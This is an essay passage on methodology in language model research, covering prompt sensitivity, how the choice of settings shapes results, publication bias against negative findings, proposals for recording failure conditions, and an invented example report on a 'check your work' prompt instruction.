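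The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance, because GPT-5.4 was more stable in meaning on all six datasets and Gemini was more stable in wording on five. On the sixth, Natural Questions, GPT-5.4 was more stable in wording by only 0.019, which is well within the margin of error given 16 prompts and Gemini's large variation between them.

The paper's claim that larger models are no more stable than smaller ones is less secure. Omar and colleagues report overall scores for internal activity of 0.127 for Gemma 7B and 0.075 for Gemma 2B, and say these scores weight every prompt equally. Each of the six datasets has 16 prompts, so a model's overall score should equal the average of its six published dataset scores. For Gemma 7B, that average is only about 0.06, which would make it the more stable of the two. The overall score for Llama 8B is also higher than the average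 of its six dataset scores.

Low instability is not always desirable. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question has an instability score of 0. One variation shortened "Who is the richest person in the world who didn't finish high school?" to "Richest high school dropout?", and a user who types the short version may well want a shorter answer. The scores therefore depend on which requests the researchers decided to count as equivalent.

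### What the chosen settings leave out

Choosing the settings can determine the result. In the depression study, Baihan Lin calculated how often two randomly chosen raters disagreed about whether to flag a person:

| Raters included | Number | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 44% |
| Those that ranked people reasonably well | 540 | 40% |
| Those with the most clinically defensible methods | 44 | 31% |
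| Those that also met minimum rates for correct decisions | 75 | 12% |

All four figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would get a very different impression from one who saw only the last. A researcher who wants a finding to look robust can fill the list with near-identical options, and a critic can add unreasonable ones. Publishing the list before running the tests makes this harder, but people can still disagree about which options belong on it.

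Testing more settings also means testing each one less thoroughly. Suppose a researcher can collect 12,800 answers and spreads them over 128 settings, with 100 questions in each. If accuracy is about 80%, the standard error is 0.7 points for the average effect of a feature, but 4 points for the score in any one setting. The researcher will know the average effects well but may miss a serious failure in a single setting. Nobody can read 12,800 answers closely, and researchers often discover by reading answers that a scoring script is rejecting correct solutions. Trials with people are even harder to spread across settings, since few hospitals could run 128 versions of a six-month study.

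When a finding holds in every setting tested, that result supports it only for the kinds of setting that researchers sampled. If they draw 128 settings at random from a population and the finding holds in all of them, they can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 2.3% of that population, because $(1 - 0.023)^{128} \approx 0.05$. This bound does not apply to settings outside the population. If all 128 prompts are single questions in English, the checking instruction could still fail in every long conversation or in every other language.

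In another commentary on integrative experiment design, Katiyar, Bonnefon and colleagues recommend collecting large, representative samples of real-world material to discover features researchers would not have thought of. For language models, this could mean reading real conversations before choosing what to vary. This might have helped in research on persuasion, because a factorial design that varied the features Hölbling and colleagues examined (model, topic and format) would still have shown every participant the persuasive message.

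## Reporting where a finding fails

Researchers who test a finding in 128 settings will usually see it fail in some. What they publish about those failures affects how much a reader can learn from the other settings.

A failure condition is a setting, or a describable class of settings, in which a finding does not hold. For example, the checking instruction might raise accuracy on arithmetic but not on questions about everyday physics. A claim that it fails on physics needs evidence, just as a claim that it works does, and an imprecise null result is not enough. A measured gain of zero supports the claim of failure if the 95% interval runs from −2 to 2 points, but not if it runs from −9 to 9.

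A failed study doesn't show where a finding fails. If a script crashes halfway through, the researcher learns nothing about the instruction. An untested setting isn't a failure condition either, since an instruction that hasn't been tested in Portuguese may work perfectly well in it. Many papers warn that their results "may not generalise to other models", which is true of almost any study and doesn't tell a reader which models to worry about. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, criticise lists of such warnings when authors don't show how each one applies to their own study.

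Reporting where a finding fails limits the claim to the settings where it holds, and also helps researchers test explanations for it. Suppose an instruction helps three models with arithmetic. It may make them redo their calculations, or it may make them write longer answers, which could help with any question. Either theory would explain all three successes. But if the instruction also lengthens the answers to physics questions without improving them, that is evidence against the theory about length.

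### Eight successes out of twenty

Suppose researchers try a technique in 20 settings chosen at random, find that it works in 8, and publish only those. A reader sees eight successes in eight attempts, and would naturally estimate that the technique works in 100% of settings, with a 95% interval from 63% to 100%. The full results give an estimate of 40%, with an interval from 19% to 64%.

The size of the effect is misleading too. If the technique adds 6 points in each of the 8 settings and costs 1 point in each of the other 12, its average effect is

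$$\frac{8 \times 6 - 12 \times 1}{20} = 1.8 \text{ points}$$

A meta-analysis of the published results would give 6 points, more than three times as much, and would show no heterogeneity because those results all agree.

All eight published results may be true. If the technique did nothing, chance would produce a significant gain in only about one setting in forty, so gains in eight of twenty settings are good evidence of a real effect. But the reader overestimates how widely that effect applies.

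The missing results might also have shown where the technique works. Suppose 9 of the 20 settings involved calculation, and the technique worked in 8 of those and in none of the other 11. Anyone with all 20 results could see the pattern. Someone with only the 8 published results might notice that they all involve calculation, but couldn't tell whether the researchers had tried anything else.

### How often papers report failures

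The available figures suggest that researchers seldom publish negative results. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) used a classifier to judge the stance of research papers and found that fewer than 4% were negative. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined research that uses machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. The papers in the first study are older than today's chatbots, and the second study covers a field far from language models, so the current rate for language model research could be different.

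Researchers can study the limitations of language models without reporting where their own findings fail. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, found that research on these limitations had grown to over 30% of papers about language models by 2025, but showing that a well-known model fails at something can be a success for the researcher who shows it. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, think such papers are easier to publish than those in which a researcher's own new method brings no improvement. Reporting a failure condition is usually more like reporting that a new method brought no improvement, because it limits the researcher's own claim.

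ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, require papers to include a section on limitations. *What Limits Us?* (2026) found that this rule sharply changed reporting, and that only 95 papers (0.60%) lacked the section afterwards. But the section may not cover the right problems. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 72 papers on security and software engineering, all of which had at least one problem specific to language models. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems the reviewers found.

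Some venues now invite negative results. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP has run since 2020 but is small, with 118 papers in its first six years, 17 of them in 2025. In 2026 its organisers planned to ask authors to nominate the study that had reported the original positive result, so that both could be discussed together. ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* workshop focused on language models in April 2026. It asked authors to describe a problem, a solution from earlier research, what happened when they tried it and why it failed, and to end with the conditions under which the solution does and doesn't work.

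NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, added negative results as a type of paper in its main track. But its reviewer guidelines require more than a failed experiment. The result has to be surprising and change how researchers approach an important question, and few failure conditions would qualify. Hardly anyone would be surprised that checking doesn't help with everyday physics, although a company that writes prompts would like to know. The best place for most failure conditions is therefore the paper that reports the finding, even if only in an appendix.

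### What four proposals ask authors to record

A single failure does not show that a model can't do a task, even though a single success shows that it can. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) list four possible causes of a failure: no language model can do the task, this particular model can't, its later training makes it refuse or distort the answer, or the prompt doesn't bring out an ability it has. A researcher who mistakes the cause may discourage useful work by blaming language models in general for a bad prompt, or may waste months rewording a prompt when the model has a real limit.

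Argyle and colleagues, who write for political and social scientists, therefore ask researchers to record the model, the date, how they accessed it, all its parameters (such as temperature) and the complete prompts. An appendix should describe the other prompts and models they tried. Their list omits the scoring rule, which was the main problem in the arithmetic example, though elsewhere they ask researchers to decide in advance what counts as success. They do not test whether these standards help.

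In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends that researchers preregister their studies by publicly recording the prompts, model settings, analyses and limits of the intended claim before they collect data. Because prompts often need trial and error, they can register in two stages, first the plan for developing the test and then the experiment itself. Lin also recommends that they disclose the prompts they abandoned and state which findings most need checking on other models or versions. The paper is a tutorial with no data of its own, so it doesn't show that studies that follow the workflow are more reliable.

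Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, say that authors must report whether they tested a result on other models or at other times. They say authors should also sort the failures they observed into categories and report how often each occurred, which is the closest the group comes to asking for the conditions under which a finding fails. The group, too, argues for the benefits of its guidelines without measuring them.

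Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that researchers used to have good reason not to publish failures, because finding someone else's failed attempt took more effort than trying again, but that language models can now search such records easily. Lee proposes that authors classify each failure as a faulty method, a sound experiment with a negative result, or a case where nobody can tell which. Lee acknowledges that the argument has not been tested empirically and that the classification is preliminary.

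Some evidence supports a related reform, Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the results. Lee cites a comparison in psychology that found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose this format for claims they already doubt, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many negative results normally go unpublished.

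None of this measures whether readers who know the failure conditions make better predictions. Lee proposes an experiment in which language models would predict the outcomes of clinical trials after reading about related trials that had succeeded, related trials that had failed, or both. Researchers could adapt it to findings about language models by showing one group of forecasters only the settings where a technique had worked, and another group the settings where it had failed as well. Both groups would then predict its effect in new settings.

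### A model report

A short report on the checking instruction might look like this. The finding and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ending a prompt with "Check your work, then finish with the answer" raises accuracy on English school arithmetic problems by 3 to 8 points in models that solve 70% to 85% of them without it. |
| Settings tested | Models A, B, C and D (exact versions in the appendix), through online services, 10–14 March 2026, default temperature. Five wordings of the instruction. 500 arithmetic problems, 500 everyday physics questions and 60 logic puzzles. A script looked for the final answer anywhere in the output, and two people checked 200 outputs. |
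| Settings where it failed | Arithmetic with model D, which solves 98% without the instruction: −0.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 0.2). Everyday physics with all four models: 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.7). |
| Settings untested or unclear | Untested: other languages, fractions, long conversations. Unclear: logic puzzles, 2 points (−3 to 7). |
| Suspected cause | On arithmetic, the models corrected 29% of their wrong answers and spoiled 1% of their right ones, so a model with few wrong answers gains nothing. On physics they rarely changed an answer, perhaps because there was nothing to recalculate. |
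| Expiry check | For each new version of a model, and by March 2027 at the latest, test 2,000 new arithmetic problems with and without the instruction. Drop the claim for any model that gains less than 2 points. |

The explanation for model D is better supported than the one for physics. With the reported rates of correcting and spoiling answers, the earlier formula for the checking instruction predicts a change of about −0.4 points for model D, close to the measured −0.5. The explanation for physics is only a guess, but the problem is unlikely to come from a single bad prompt or a single model, because the test used five wordings and four models.

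The expiry check is there because models change, a problem Lin calls "methodological half-life". It takes little work, and readers can see from it what result would show that the claim no longer holds.

### Objections to reporting failures

Authors need to report a finding's failures only in the settings they tried that a reader would expect the claim to cover. A finding can fail in endlessly many settings, but someone who tests 20 has at most 20 results to report, and can often group the failures under one description. Lee warns that reporting many trivial failures might be worse than the present lack of reporting. Under this limit, authors can leave out trivial failures such as an instruction for arithmetic doing nothing for limericks.

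Career incentives are a more practical obstacle. *Reproducibility* (2025) points out that journals often reject negative results, which also take time to write up and earn few citations. Appeals to honesty won't remove these incentives, but the ACL and EMNLP rule shows that conferences can get nearly every author to include a section. To avoid empty warnings, a rule could ask for the measured effect in at least one setting where the authors expected trouble. Karl and colleagues also suggest that reviewers make a first decision before they see the results. They advise against rating papers higher for describing failures, because this would be unfair to authors who have none worth reporting and might encourage "fake failures". Reporting a failure condition hurts an author's career less than publishing a wholly negative paper, because the paper still has a positive finding.

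Developers may also fix a failure after someone publishes it. A working fix helps users and makes the report out of date, though still correct about the version it names. But a developer can train a model on the published examples without fixing the general problem. Argyle and colleagues mention that several leading models failed to count the Rs in "strawberry". A model could learn the answer for that word and still miscount the letters in others. Researchers can detect this by keeping some test questions private, or by writing new ones of the same kind for the expiry check.

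The hardest objection to answer is that a claim with enough exceptions predicts nothing. "The technique works, except in these twelve settings" fits all 20 results in the earlier example but gives no guidance about a twenty-first. "It works when the task involves calculation" gets one of the 20 wrong, but it makes a prediction about any new task. Exceptions are therefore useful when someone can recognise them in advance.

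Getting 19 of 20 right is weak evidence for the rule about calculation, because the researchers chose the rule after seeing the results. They should test it on new settings and compare it with the simplest alternative, always predicting failure, which would have been right in 12 of the 20. If the rule does no better than this alternative on the new settings, nobody has yet found a pattern in the exceptions, and a company that wants to use the technique should test it on its own task first.
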